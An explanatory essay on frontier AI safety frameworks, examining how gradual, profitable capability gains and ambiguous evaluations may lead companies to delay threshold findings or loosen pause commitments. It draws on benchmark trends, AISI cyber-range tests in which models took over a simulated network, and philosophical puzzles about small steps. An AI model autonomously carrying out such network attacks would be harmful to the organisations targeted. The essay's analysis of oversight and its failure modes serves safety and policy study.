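# How steady, profitable AI progress strains safety commitments tied to capability thresholds

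## What threshold commitments are and why steady progress might undermine them

An if-then commitment is a promise that if an artificial intelligence (AI) model has a stated dangerous capability, stated safeguards must be in place, or work must stop until they are. Since 2023, twelve AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have published policies that contain these or similar promises. Each company has its own name for its policy, but the general term is frontier safety framework. A framework sets out which capabilities worry the company, how it will test for them, which safeguards it will add and who decides. This approach assumes that a company can tell when its models have become dangerous and that it will then act. Both assumptions become less reliable when each model is only a little more capable than the last and brings in money.

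### One commitment, taken apart

*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) works through one such promise at length. Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea in 2023. He is not a neutral party, since he is married to the president of Anthropic, has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her, and later led the writing of Anthropic's current policy. His example concerns chemical and biological weapons. Few people know how to make such weapons, and very few of those want to. A model that could do the work of an expert adviser would put that knowledge within reach of anyone determined to get it.

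The "if" part names a capability threshold, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire. A model reaches it when it can coach a malicious person until that person has a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. Karnofsky's footnotes specify that the person has a college education but no deep expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend. A "substantial" chance means something like more than 10 percent. Karnofsky leaves "catastrophic" open but offers Covid-19, with its 7 to 13 million excess deaths, as a reference point. Anthropic (2023), in the first version of its policy, set the bar at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. People who agree that no model should help cause a catastrophe may therefore differ by a factor of a thousand on how much harm counts as one.

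Models can be more or less skilled at this sort of coaching, and the threshold is one point on that scale. Company frameworks mostly define it with adjectives. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), or RSP, sets the threshold where a model can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use such weapons. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets it at "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, compared with the tools available in 2021. That wording appears in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that builds tests for dangerous capabilities. Neither company gives a budget or a success rate. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of all twelve, found many commitments so vague that a reader could hardly use them to predict a company's decisions or to tell afterwards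 whether it had kept its word.

Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a brief from an industry body, compares thresholds based on training compute, risk and capability. Training compute is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger. Risk, the probability of a disaster multiplied by its size, would be the direct measure, but nobody can yet estimate it well. Capability lies somewhere between the two and became the usual choice. The Forum still lists as an open question how to determine that a model has crossed a threshold.

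The first difficulty is that no one can run the ideal test. In Karnofsky's version, amateurs with basic equipment and access to the model would try to produce and release a real weapon, and researchers would compare them with a control group that had only search engines and textbooks. Evaluators can instead set volunteers laboratory tasks that resemble the hardest parts of the work but use a harmless organism. They can also have a human expert play the part of a future model over a chat channel, see where the advice helps most, and build questions from the transcripts. Or they can quiz the model on chemistry and biology, which is the cheapest method and was the most common when Karnofsky wrote.

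Evaluators deliberately make the quiz easier than the real task. A model that fails it is unlikely to be able to coach an amateur through making a weapon, but passing doesn't show that a model can. These tests are therefore good for showing that a model is safely below a threshold but poor for showing that it is above one. A model may also score too high because it memorised the answers, or too low because the testers' prompts and tools failed to bring out its abilities.

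Companies allow for such errors with a safety buffer, which means they act some margin before a model reaches the threshold. Under Anthropic's first RSP, which Karnofsky quotes on this point, the company would test at every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of training effort that counts better algorithms as well as more hardware. It aimed to set its alarm at one-sixth of the level of concern. If a model fell just under the alarm at one test, its successor at the next test would have four times the effective compute, or about two-thirds of the dangerous level, so Anthropic would catch it in time. This only works if capability rises steadily with compute and doesn't jump between tests.

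Someone must then decide from the results whether the model has reached the threshold. This decision is the trigger finding. OpenAI made one in August 2026 about Astra, a then unreleased model, writing in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities". OpenAI no longer had grounds for believing that Astra was incapable of the worst attacks, though it had not shown that Astra could carry them out. A framework that accepts this as enough for a trigger finding is much stricter than one that requires proof, even if both name the same threshold.

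Under the "then" part of Karnofsky's example, the developer may release the model only in ways that would reliably prevent a determined person from getting weapons advice from it, and must store the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) where terrorists would be very unlikely to get them. A developer that cannot do both should not deploy the model or even keep it. In practice, he says, that probably means halting further development once there are warning signs. A promise to stop in this way is a pause commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* has an early version, under which the company would pause training or delay release whenever its ability to build larger models outpaced its ability to meet its own safety rules. OpenAI requires safeguards before release for a "High" capability, and during development as well for a "Critical" one.

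Karnofsky addressed his example to "a company or regulator", leaving open who decides. Under the existing frameworks the company decides, and outsiders often cannot tell who inside it has the last word. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, publishes the *AI Safety Index* (2026). Its reviewers objected that OpenAI's leadership can override the Safety Advisory Group, the internal panel that approves the company's thresholds. They could not establish which body at Google DeepMind, if any, could halt a release without the agreement of its executives.

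Finally, companies have ways out of their commitments. A competitor clause makes a company's duties depend on what its rivals do. Karnofsky suggested wording that would let a developer stop following its commitments if someone who ignores them is close to building a more capable model. A company can also make the related marginal risk argument, that releasing a model adds little danger because other developers' models already pose the same one. Or it can amend its framework, which all twelve frameworks in METR's comparison allow.

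### Where the idea came from and how far it spread

METR, then called ARC Evals, developed the basic proposal in 2023 with advisers including the researcher Paul Christiano. Anthropic published the first company policy on 19 September that year, and METR published the general case for such policies a week later in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). METR asked that a policy cover the capabilities that would make further scaling unsafe, the protections in force, the procedure for catching early warnings, the response if protections fall behind, and a way for outsiders to check. OpenAI followed in December with a first version of its Preparedness Framework. The British government also promoted the idea. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, "in the extreme", not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not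 keep below those thresholds. Four more signed later.

Companies were slower to publish frameworks than to sign the Seoul commitments. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counted at least twelve companies with frameworks by November 2025, more than twice as many as at the start of that year. In March 2026, Williams and Freund also counted twelve in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, and noted that lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union had built on the frameworks in their own rules. Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) both signed at Seoul, but in July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still urging them, along with Alibaba and DeepSeek, to publish a full framework.

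Not all twelve frameworks are if-then commitments in the strict sense. METR found in December 2025 that nine contained capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting a release and eight had conditions for halting development. The dangers they most often cover are biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is unusually specific. A model meets it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of competitive, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation. Painter (2025) explained in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* that this threshold matters to companies that mainly fear weapons because, once AI systems can improve themselves, it is hard to put an upper limit on anything else they can do.

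### What the promises were for

In 2023, people who expected catastrophic AI within a few years were arguing with people who thought the worry premature, and neither side could prove its case. METR wanted a policy both could accept. Those who expect a dangerous capability soon should welcome a rule that requires strong safeguards as soon as the capability appears. Those who expect it late or never are agreeing to little more than testing. Painter, METR's policy director, said in substance that if the sceptics are right, nothing further happens to them. A commentary in the newsletter Transformer recommended the approach for the same reason, as a way to base regulation on evidence without waiting for a disaster.

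The bargain works only if the evaluations are accurate enough, a condition METR states in parentheses. If they aren't, the two sides have only postponed their disagreement, and they will argue over whether a particular model has reached the threshold when it is finished and waiting for release.

Threshold commitments had a second purpose that does not depend on any company ever pausing. Painter observed that company leaders tend to see the teams that build models as essential to the business, and safety and security as nice to have. A commitment changes this because unfinished security work could delay the next model. He reported that companies with such policies put more people and attention into safeguards than he thought they otherwise would have. Karnofsky likewise hoped that companies would use their thresholds to plan years ahead. So even if no company would ever actually pause, the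 frameworks may still have been worth writing.

The originators of threshold commitments did not believe voluntary promises would be enough. METR wrote in 2023 that it expected them to fall short, and presented them as preparation for regulation. Karnofsky warned against expecting them to keep companies from "racing toward large commercial opportunities".

### The argument from steady progress

That warning names a motive. It does not explain how a company that made its promise sincerely, and never decided to break it, might end up not keeping it. A fuller version of the worry goes like this:

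1. Capability rises in small steps.
2. No single step looks different enough from the one before to justify stopping there.
3. Each step brings reward, and stopping brings loss.
4. Tests cannot settle whether a model has crossed the line.
5. Those who make the trigger finding bear its cost, and they can rewrite the rule.

The company will therefore be late to conclude that a capability threshold has been crossed, or will weaken or remove the commitment before it has to decide.

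This claim describes a tendency, and it depends on two conditions. The first is that small steps and inconclusive tests make it hard to tell when a model has crossed a threshold. That uncertainty would do little harm if the company had nothing to gain by continuing, because it could resolve every doubt in favor of caution. The second is that the company is rewarded for continuing and judges for itself whether a model has crossed the threshold, which gives it reason to resolve doubts in favor of continuing. If the threshold were unmistakable, even a company that badly wanted to continue would at least have to break its commitment publicly.

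A sudden jump in capability would count against premise 1, for example if one model failed nearly every task on a test of hacking skill and its successor passed nearly all of them. Whether progress looks smooth also depends on the measure, because an average over many tasks can rise gradually while one dangerous skill among them appears suddenly. Smooth progress can also help threshold commitments, since Anthropic's buffer depended on it.

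A company that halted at one particular model and could explain to outsiders why it stopped there, and not at the previous model, would be strong evidence against premise 2. Evidence that companies kept to an arbitrary line would be nearly as strong. Drivers can obey a speed limit even though nothing special happens at that exact speed.

Premise 3 is about money and competitive position. It would be weaker if a developer paused and kept its customers, or if safeguards cost little compared with what the model earns. The burden varies with a developer's size. Painter described small firms, some with fewer than thirty employees, that might have to take everyone off research to meet the stricter security requirements. In August 2026 OpenAI, a much larger company, began requiring a form of monitoring that adds roughly 20 percent to the computing its most capable training runs need, according to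 *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

Premise 4 would be hard to defend if separate teams tested the same model without seeing each other's results, regularly reached the same verdict, and later experience confirmed those verdicts. Its defenders can cite sources on the companies' own side. Karnofsky thought it would probably never be possible to rule out a tripwire capability completely, and Anthropic now concedes that it cannot specify in much detail beforehand which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. But doubt alone does not delay a finding. Where "cannot rule out" is enough to trigger the safeguards, as it was with Astra, doubt makes the finding come sooner. So premise 4 supports the conclusion only if the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to stop.

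Anthropic itself has described the incentive in premise 5. Williams and Freund list it among the company's reasons for rewriting its policy in February 2026. Reaching a higher threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had a motive not to declare that it had reached one. A company that promptly declared it had reached a threshold, against its own interest, and then accepted the losses would be evidence against the premise. OpenAI's response to Astra, described in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), may be an example. Giving an outside body the power to make the finding would remove half of the premise, and preventing the company from amending the rule alone would remove the other half.

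Companies also revise their safety frameworks for good reasons, so the claim that steady progress erodes their commitments needs to be tested. Karnofsky predicted in 2024 that many of the evaluations and safeguards of the day could look ill-conceived within a year or two. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its RSP in under three years, and the February 2026 rewrite removed its pause commitment. The number of versions doesn't show whether a company is learning or its commitments are eroding. Erosion would be more likely if the changes loosened the rules more often than they tightened them, and if the loosening came just as a model neared a threshold. It is harder to establish whether a company was late to find that a model had crossed a threshold, because that means comparing the date of the finding with the date when the company first had enough evidence to make it, and much of that evidence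 stays inside the company.

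## Whether AI capability rises smoothly or in jumps

The argument from steady progress starts with the claim that capability rises in small steps. Researchers have argued over this since 2022, partly because some measured general ability, averaged over many tests, while others measured success on one particular task. Companies release models only occasionally as they make progress internally, so consecutive releases can look far apart in capability. The harm people do with these models also depends on who has access and how well the targets are defended.

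### The dispute over emergent abilities

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text, and its training loss measures how wrong the predictions are. Loss falls smoothly as developers add computing power and data. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) collected cases in which useful skills did not improve as smoothly. It called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. On some tasks, models did no better than chance up to a certain size and far better beyond it. If dangerous skills behaved this way, a company could test one model, find nothing, and then find the full skill in the next.

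Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from the scoring. An exact-match test gives no credit for a nearly right answer, so a model can improve for a long time before its score rises. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that the same abilities improved smoothly under measures that capture partial progress, such as the probability the model gives to each correct piece of the answer.

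That explanation covers only some cases. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues tested models saved at different points in training on two large multiple-choice exams. They scored the answers by accuracy, by the probability of the right option, and by the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the model's probabilities and the correct answer. All three measures began to improve only after training loss dropped below a certain value. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, also found that continuous measures smooth away some jumps but not others. In some experiments, models that differed only in their random starting points split into a group that acquired the skill and a group that did not. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) concludes that whether capability rises smoothly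 or in jumps depends on the task and on what counts as mastering it.

For a safety threshold, partial credit is useful mainly as an early warning that a model is developing a skill. But an attacker whose code almost works has not broken in, so all-or-nothing scoring may be the right way to judge the danger, even if it tracks progress poorly.

### How small gains add up to sudden success

Suppose a task has 50 steps that must all go right, and a model gets each one right with the same probability *p*, independently of the others. Its chance of finishing the task is *p*⁵⁰, which is about 8 percent if the model is 95 percent reliable per step and about 61 percent if it is 99 percent reliable.

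| Reliability per step | Chance of finishing 10 steps | Chance of finishing 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 60% | 8% |
| 98% | 82% | 36% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

The success rate rises steeply but not instantly. Going from finishing one attempt in ten to nine in ten requires cutting the error rate per step from about 4.5 percent to 0.2 percent. If each new model halved the error rate, that would take four or five models. On real tasks, a model that corrects its own mistakes will do better than the formula predicts. One especially hard step can also make the rise more abrupt, by keeping the success rate at zero until a model gets that step right.

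The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has run a similar test. It built a simulated company network that takes an attacker 32 steps to control fully, about 20 hours' work for a human expert. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished. The later Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and was the first model to finish, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts. If all steps were equally hard and each attempt ended at the first failure, those averages would correspond to a reliability of about 95 percent per step for Opus 4.6 and just under 98 percent for Mythos Preview. These assumptions fit the results only loosely, because they imply that Opus 4.6 should have finished about twice in ten attempts. Still, a gain of two or three percentage points per step is enough to produce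 most of the difference between a model that never takes over the network and one that sometimes does.

### The trend since 2023

Single benchmarks are poor guides to a long trend because models tend to reach the top score within one to three years. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this scale Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI calculates that the highest score has risen at a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. Thirteen models set records between then and June 2026. The first gain, from OpenAI's o1-mini to its o1, was six points, and no later gain was much above three. For recent models the 90 percent range around a single score is five or six points wide, so a typical gain is smaller than the measurement error.

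The line has also predicted well. Epoch fitted it to models released up to June 2026, and it predicts a score of between 165 and 166 for early September, with a 90 percent range of 162 to 171. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released around then, scored 166, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

Before September 2024, however, the record rose by only 6 points a year. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested how well eight kinds of curve predicted later results on four measures of capability. On three measures, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for older models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The second line starts higher and climbs two to three times as fast. In September 2024 the gap between the two lines on the index was just under five points, or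 about nine months of progress at the old pace. This is the clearest jump in general capability on record, though it may be narrower than it looks. The three measures lean towards mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers automatically, and the fourth, a coding test that allows five attempts and no outside tools, showed no break. It also takes later data to tell a lasting change of pace from one good release, and Epoch's report came out nineteen months after the break.

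METR measures AI progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete. It pays skilled professionals to do software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, times them, and has the model attempt each task six times. It then fits a curve of the model's chance of success against the time a person needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the time horizon as the task length at which this curve crosses 50 percent. The horizon measures task difficulty, and a model with a two-hour horizon usually needs much less than two hours to do a task that takes a person two hours.

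METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the time horizon has doubled every 196 days since 2019. The doubling time is 131 days for the period since 2023, with a range of 107 to 161, and 89 days for the period since 2024, for which METR gives no range. Some of the speed-up comes from the choice of tasks, since METR's previous set gave 165 days for the period since 2023. Later in 2026, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reported that correcting a mistake had lowered some recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent. Even perfectly regular doubling is smooth only in ratios, because each doubling adds as many hours to the horizon as all the progress before it.

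Although this average rises smoothly, performance on individual tasks tends to jump from failure to success. GPT-5 was tested on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, which is close to its own time horizon. It succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The average rises gradually because the jumps happen at different times for different tasks. A dangerous skill may depend on just a few tasks, so it could appear more abruptly than the average rises.

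### Claude Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview is the strongest candidate for a jump in a dangerous skill. Anthropic released it in April 2026 to selected organisations under Project Glasswing, a programme for securing important software. *Quick thoughts about Mythos*, a commentary written shortly afterwards, described the change as "Gradually, then suddenly". Palo Alto Networks, a security company with early access to it and other new models, called them "a step-change in capability", according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. A security company has an interest in alarming its customers, but independent tests partly support the description.

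Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates finding a flaw in software from writing an exploit, the code that takes advantage of the flaw. About fifteen benchmarks, mostly of exploit writing, put Mythos Preview seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was three months ahead, with a range of 1 to 5. Several of the tests first used to compare the two models were so easy for both that Mythos Preview's jump in capability showed up only when harder benchmarks came out.

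The jump was also larger for the public than for Anthropic. A version of Mythos Preview saved partway through development was about as good at cyber tasks as GPT-5.5. Anthropic could observe that version, but its customers never used it. The version that Project Glasswing members received in April was much stronger.

The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. Twenty-one notable organisations disclosed serious flaws at 142 percent above their 2025 rate in April 2026 and 262 percent above it in May. In June the count reached about 1,300, roughly 3.5 times the record before Mythos, according to *Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026). But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in free use of Mythos Preview, and people who search much harder find more flaws even with the same tool. In curl, a heavily audited code library that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor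 flaw and raised four false alarms. Much of the spike may therefore reflect a jump in effort rather than in capability.

On METR's broader measure, Mythos Preview is roughly in line with the recent trend. METR tested an early version in March and estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95 percent range of 8.5 to 55 hours. The figure is rough because only five of METR's 228 tasks are that long. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5 hours and 20 minutes in November 2025, and the recent trend of doubling every 89 days would have brought that to about 13 hours by mid-March, well within the range. A METR researcher noted in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the slower trend of 2019 to 2025 implied just under 20 hours only at the end of 2026. By that trend, Mythos Preview was most of a year early.

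### A leap on one test

GPT-6 Astra produced an even more dramatic result on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out. R&D World reported that every leading model scored below 1 percent when the benchmark launched. Astra scored 62.7 percent under the standard test conditions and 99.9 percent with software that preserved its hidden reasoning between moves, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. More than a third of the higher score therefore depended on that software. The comparison with the launch models also leaves out GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released in between.

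Recent gains in several narrow skills have not shown up as comparable jumps in a general index. OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* notes that Astra performed about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol on the Intelligence Index, a composite of tests by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. On the firm's index for coding agents, Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that Astra gained 7 points. Other narrow skills have risen as quickly. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90 percent of runs at its basic difficulty. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* found large gains over GPT-5.5 on several puzzles that the models had to answer without written reasoning.

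### Harm outside the laboratory

Harm from cyberattacks has not visibly jumped along with AI's ability to write exploits. In *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents*, Edelman compared polls from June and September 2026 and found no detectable increase in the share of American adults affected. Such polls would miss most attacks on companies and governments. *AI Hacking Incidents*, a public record of cyberattacks in which attackers used or probably used AI, lists 27 for 2024, 80 for 2025 and 177 for 2026 up to 17 November. AI reportedly carried out part of the attack itself in 79 of the 177, compared with 13 of the 80 in 2025. These are counts of published reports, so growing attention could account for some of the rise.

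Limited access may explain part of the delay between capability and harm. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, and defenders used the time to repair flaws. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's controls, are six to seven months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart. If harm depends mainly on open-weight models, it could rise sharply while the most advanced models are changing little.

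### Which thresholds a break would mark

Premise 1 is therefore mostly right about general ability, except in September 2024. It is less reliable for particular skills, which can advance by half a year's worth of progress or more in a single release. Whether a company sees a jump at its threshold depends on how it has defined the threshold.

A jump is most likely to be visible when a capability is defined as all-or-nothing, such as carrying out a complete cyberattack without human help. Testers can then name the first model to do it, as AISI did. But even that result is not clear-cut. Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, on a network with no active defenders, and was still improving when it reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) per attempt. It would probably have done better with a higher limit. A model could therefore pass a threshold months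 after its release because someone spent more on running it.

When a threshold refers to a degree of help, as Anthropic's and OpenAI's do for biological weapons, no single event marks when a model crosses it. The help grows with every better answer. A sudden rise on one biology test might prompt a closer look, but it would not show that the help had become significant.

Anthropic's automated-research threshold combines a gradual measure with one that is closer to all-or-nothing. The gradual measure is a doubling in the pace of AI progress, and Globaia describes METR's November 2026 assessment of that pace at Anthropic as a subjective estimate. The other is the replacement of all the company's researchers, which could be prevented by a single kind of essential work that AI cannot do. The threshold could therefore look distant until shortly before a model reaches it. In *How good are Fable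 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work, and none of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

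## Why no single small step looks like the place to stop

According to premise 2, a company will find no good reason to stop at one model rather than the one before, because the two look too much alike. Philosophers have studied this difficulty through puzzles about heaps of sand and electric shocks, and Cold War strategists encountered it in disputes over borders. Their work supports the premise as a prediction of what people do when they judge one step at a time, but it gives much less support to the idea that they are right to do so.

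### Heaps and slippery slopes

The oldest version of this problem is the sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for heap. A million grains of sand make a heap. Taking away one grain never stops a heap from being a heap. Applying that rule often enough leads to the absurd conclusion that a single grain is a heap. Philosophers call the rule a tolerance principle because under it a small change never affects whether the word "heap" applies.

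Most philosophers of vagueness reject the tolerance rule. Some think there is an exact number of grains at which a heap stops being one, though nobody can find out what it is. Others think there are borderline cases in which no fact settles the matter. On either view, a long series of harmless-looking steps does not prove that the end result is harmless. Asgeirsson's *The Influence of the Sorites Paradox in Practical Philosophy* applies this to slippery-slope arguments. Those that rely on tolerance alone fail, but others can be respectable if they are supported by evidence about what people will probably do after the first step.

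The argument from steady progress has to be of that second, empirical kind. It can show that people are unlikely to stop at the right place, but not that no such place exists. *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* raises the obvious objection through an imaginary alien, who asks why humans don't take the steps they like and refuse the others.

### A dial with a thousand settings

*The puzzle of the self-torturer* (Quinn, 1990) describes a case in which it is surprisingly hard to decide where to stop. A man agrees to wear a device that passes electric current through his body. Its dial has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000, and he cannot feel the difference between any two neighbouring settings. Each week he may try out as many settings as he likes, after which the dial returns to where it was. He then either leaves it there or advances it by one setting and collects $10,000. He can never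 undo an advance.

If he always advances, he reaches the top after 1,000 weeks, or about 19 years. He then has $10 million and is in so much pain that he would return all the money to be rid of the device. White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, adds that the pain at any one moment need not be extreme, because it will last for the rest of the man's life.

The man saw this coming, since he had tried the high settings himself. Yet every week he reasoned that one more setting would feel no different and would make him $10,000 richer. His preferences are circular. He prefers setting 1 to setting 0, 2 to 1 and so on up to 1000, but he also prefers 0 to 1000. "Most of us are like him in one way or another," Quinn wrote, as quoted in Futility Closet's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2013). White's example is a doughnut shop on the way to the train, where one more doughnut never makes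 any difference to his health.

### What the self-torturer should do

Nobody in this debate thinks the man should go to 1000. They disagree about where his reasoning goes wrong.

Quinn's answer was to choose a stopping point in advance and keep to it. Suppose the man picks 300, which would earn him $3 million. When he gets there, he will still prefer 301 and be free to take it, but Quinn held that he should stop anyway. This means giving up the principle that a rational person may change plans whenever doing so would better serve his preferences. For Quinn, a reasonable plan that "correctly anticipated all facts" remains binding unless the man gets new information.

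An if-then commitment applies the same remedy to a company, which chooses where to stop while that point is still far off, and it has the same weakness. As Chrisoula Andreou explains in *The Real Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, under the prevailing theory of practical rationality, people must not forgo something they would prefer to have, all things considered. By that theory, the man at setting 300 ought to move to 301, and an executive who proposes one more model at the threshold is reasoning the same way.

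Andreou's own answer starts from the man's circular preferences. Wherever he stops, he would have preferred some other setting, so that cannot be what makes stopping at 1000 a mistake. But besides comparing options in pairs, people sort them into categories, such as acceptable and terrible, and it is irrational to end up with something terrible when something acceptable was available. Andreou therefore rejects the assumption that a rational person has only pairwise preferences to go on.

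Other philosophers deny that neighbouring settings all feel the same. Voorhoeve and Binmore, in *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making*, point out that the story contradicts itself. If setting 0 causes no discomfort, and every setting feels exactly like the one before, then setting 1000 causes no discomfort either. They compare the man to a meter that shows only whole kilovolts. Its reading stays the same through most small increases, but it must change at some point as the voltage climbs.

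Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy, in *Self torture and group beneficence* (1997), suggested a way to detect the difference between adjacent settings. The wearer tries each setting many times, describes the pain each time, and afterwards sees a count of her descriptions. She might find that she called one setting "slightly painful" 96.3 percent of the time and the next one 96 percent of the time, and otherwise "moderately painful". No single comparison would have revealed this. She should then expect slightly more pain at the higher setting, and at some point the increase will no longer be worth $10,000. If pain and money simply add up, there has to be such a point, because the thousand increases together outweigh $10 million, so on average each one outweighs $10,000.

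AI progress is a close parallel. On Epoch AI's index, measurement error can hide the gain from one model to the next, but not the gain over a year. A company that compares only its two latest models may honestly see no difference, even though its full test record shows a large improvement.

Voorhoeve and Binmore also consider a man who does notice a slight increase in pain and still advances every time. They think he is using a shortcut that psychologists have found in experiments. When two options are nearly equal in one respect and clearly different in another, people ignore the first respect and decide by the second. Their example, adapted from the psychologist Amos Tversky, concerns three job applicants:

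| Applicant | Intelligence | Experience |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 6 |
| Second | 3 | 4 |
| Third | 4 | 2 |

An employer is comparing three job applicants, each one point more intelligent than the last but less experienced. If the employer treats a one-point difference as no difference, they will choose the first applicant over the second, and the second over the third. But the third is two points more intelligent than the first, so if intelligence matters most to the employer, they will choose the third over the first. Voorhoeve and Binmore conclude that rational people who see themselves ignoring small differences in this way will revise their preferences. A company uses the same shortcut when it treats each model's added danger as negligible but counts its added revenue in full.

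Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, doubt that hidden increases in pain solve the puzzle. They imagine a smoker for whom each cigarette carries the same small, independent chance of causing cancer. Every choice is identical, so there is no tipping point, and the standard theory seems to permit only smoking always or never. Yet it is sensible to smoke a few cigarettes and then quit. They also insist that a person who is offered money only once for an imperceptible increase in pain should take it. It would be odd, for example, for someone with a bad back to refuse $100,000 for a single injection that made it imperceptibly worse.

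Tenenbaum and Raffman say the self-torturer has a "vague project", which is to live a life relatively free of pain. Writing a good book is another. No particular hour of work is necessary, but a writer who skips every hour will never finish. Similarly, the self-torturer's mistake lies in the whole series of advances of the dial, and any single advance need not be a mistake. Tenenbaum and Raffman therefore reject the assumption that the rationality of each choice must be judged on its own. On their account, he may stop anywhere within a range that has no exact limits.

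Luke Elson disagrees in *Tenenbaum and Raffaman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, arguing that the puzzle is an ordinary sorites. On his account, early advances are clearly worth the money, late ones clearly are not, and there is no definite answer for some in between. He argues that this requires no new theory of rationality.

Of these accounts, Tenenbaum and Raffman's comes closest to premise 2 and helps a company least. A company that accepts it knows that it must stop somewhere, but at every model it can truthfully say that stopping at the next one would be just as good. On Quinn's account, a model can be the right place to stop simply because the company chose that level beforehand for good reasons, even if it looks just like the model before. If Quinn is right, premise 2 is false in that important respect.

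Choosing where to stop is harder for a company than for Quinn's man, who can try setting 1000 and return to safety the same day. A company can't experience a catastrophe and then undo it before setting its threshold. The man also suffers all the pain himself, whereas much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people who earned nothing from it. But a company can continue past its threshold with safeguards in place, an option the man lacks.

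### Salami tactics and conspicuous lines

The self-torturer deals only with himself, but when one party makes a rule and another wants to get around it, small steps can become a deliberate method. *Salami Tactics* (2021) traces the method's name to the Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi. In the late 1940s he claimed to have beaten his rivals by getting them to give up ever larger parts of their own party, "cutting them off like slices of salami".

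In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his book *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling suggests that a child must have invented the method of getting past a limit in small steps. He describes a child whose parents have told him not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with his feet in, then stands up, which puts no more of him in the water than before. He starts to wade, at first without going any deeper, and soon his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight.

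States do the same to each other's commitments. Nearly every commitment is vague on details, and no government goes to war over a few drunken soldiers wandering across a border. An intruder can therefore start with an intrusion too small to provoke a response. He can call it an accident if the other side objects. Otherwise, he has set a precedent and can go further. This works best where there is "a continuous gradation of activity" with no sharp break between a minor trespass and a major one.

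A company with a capability threshold both takes each step and judges whether that step broke its commitment, so the threshold can shift without anyone meaning to test it.

Salami tactics sometimes fail, and Schelling thought the Soviet Union had overplayed them in Cuba. He suggested that if a country cannot defend every detail of a commitment, it may help to have a reputation for being "occasionally unreasonable", because its rivals then cannot rely on getting away with small violations. A regulator that occasionally halted a model somewhat before it reached the threshold would have a similar effect. A company enforcing its own threshold would find this hard to reproduce, because the effect depends on surprise.

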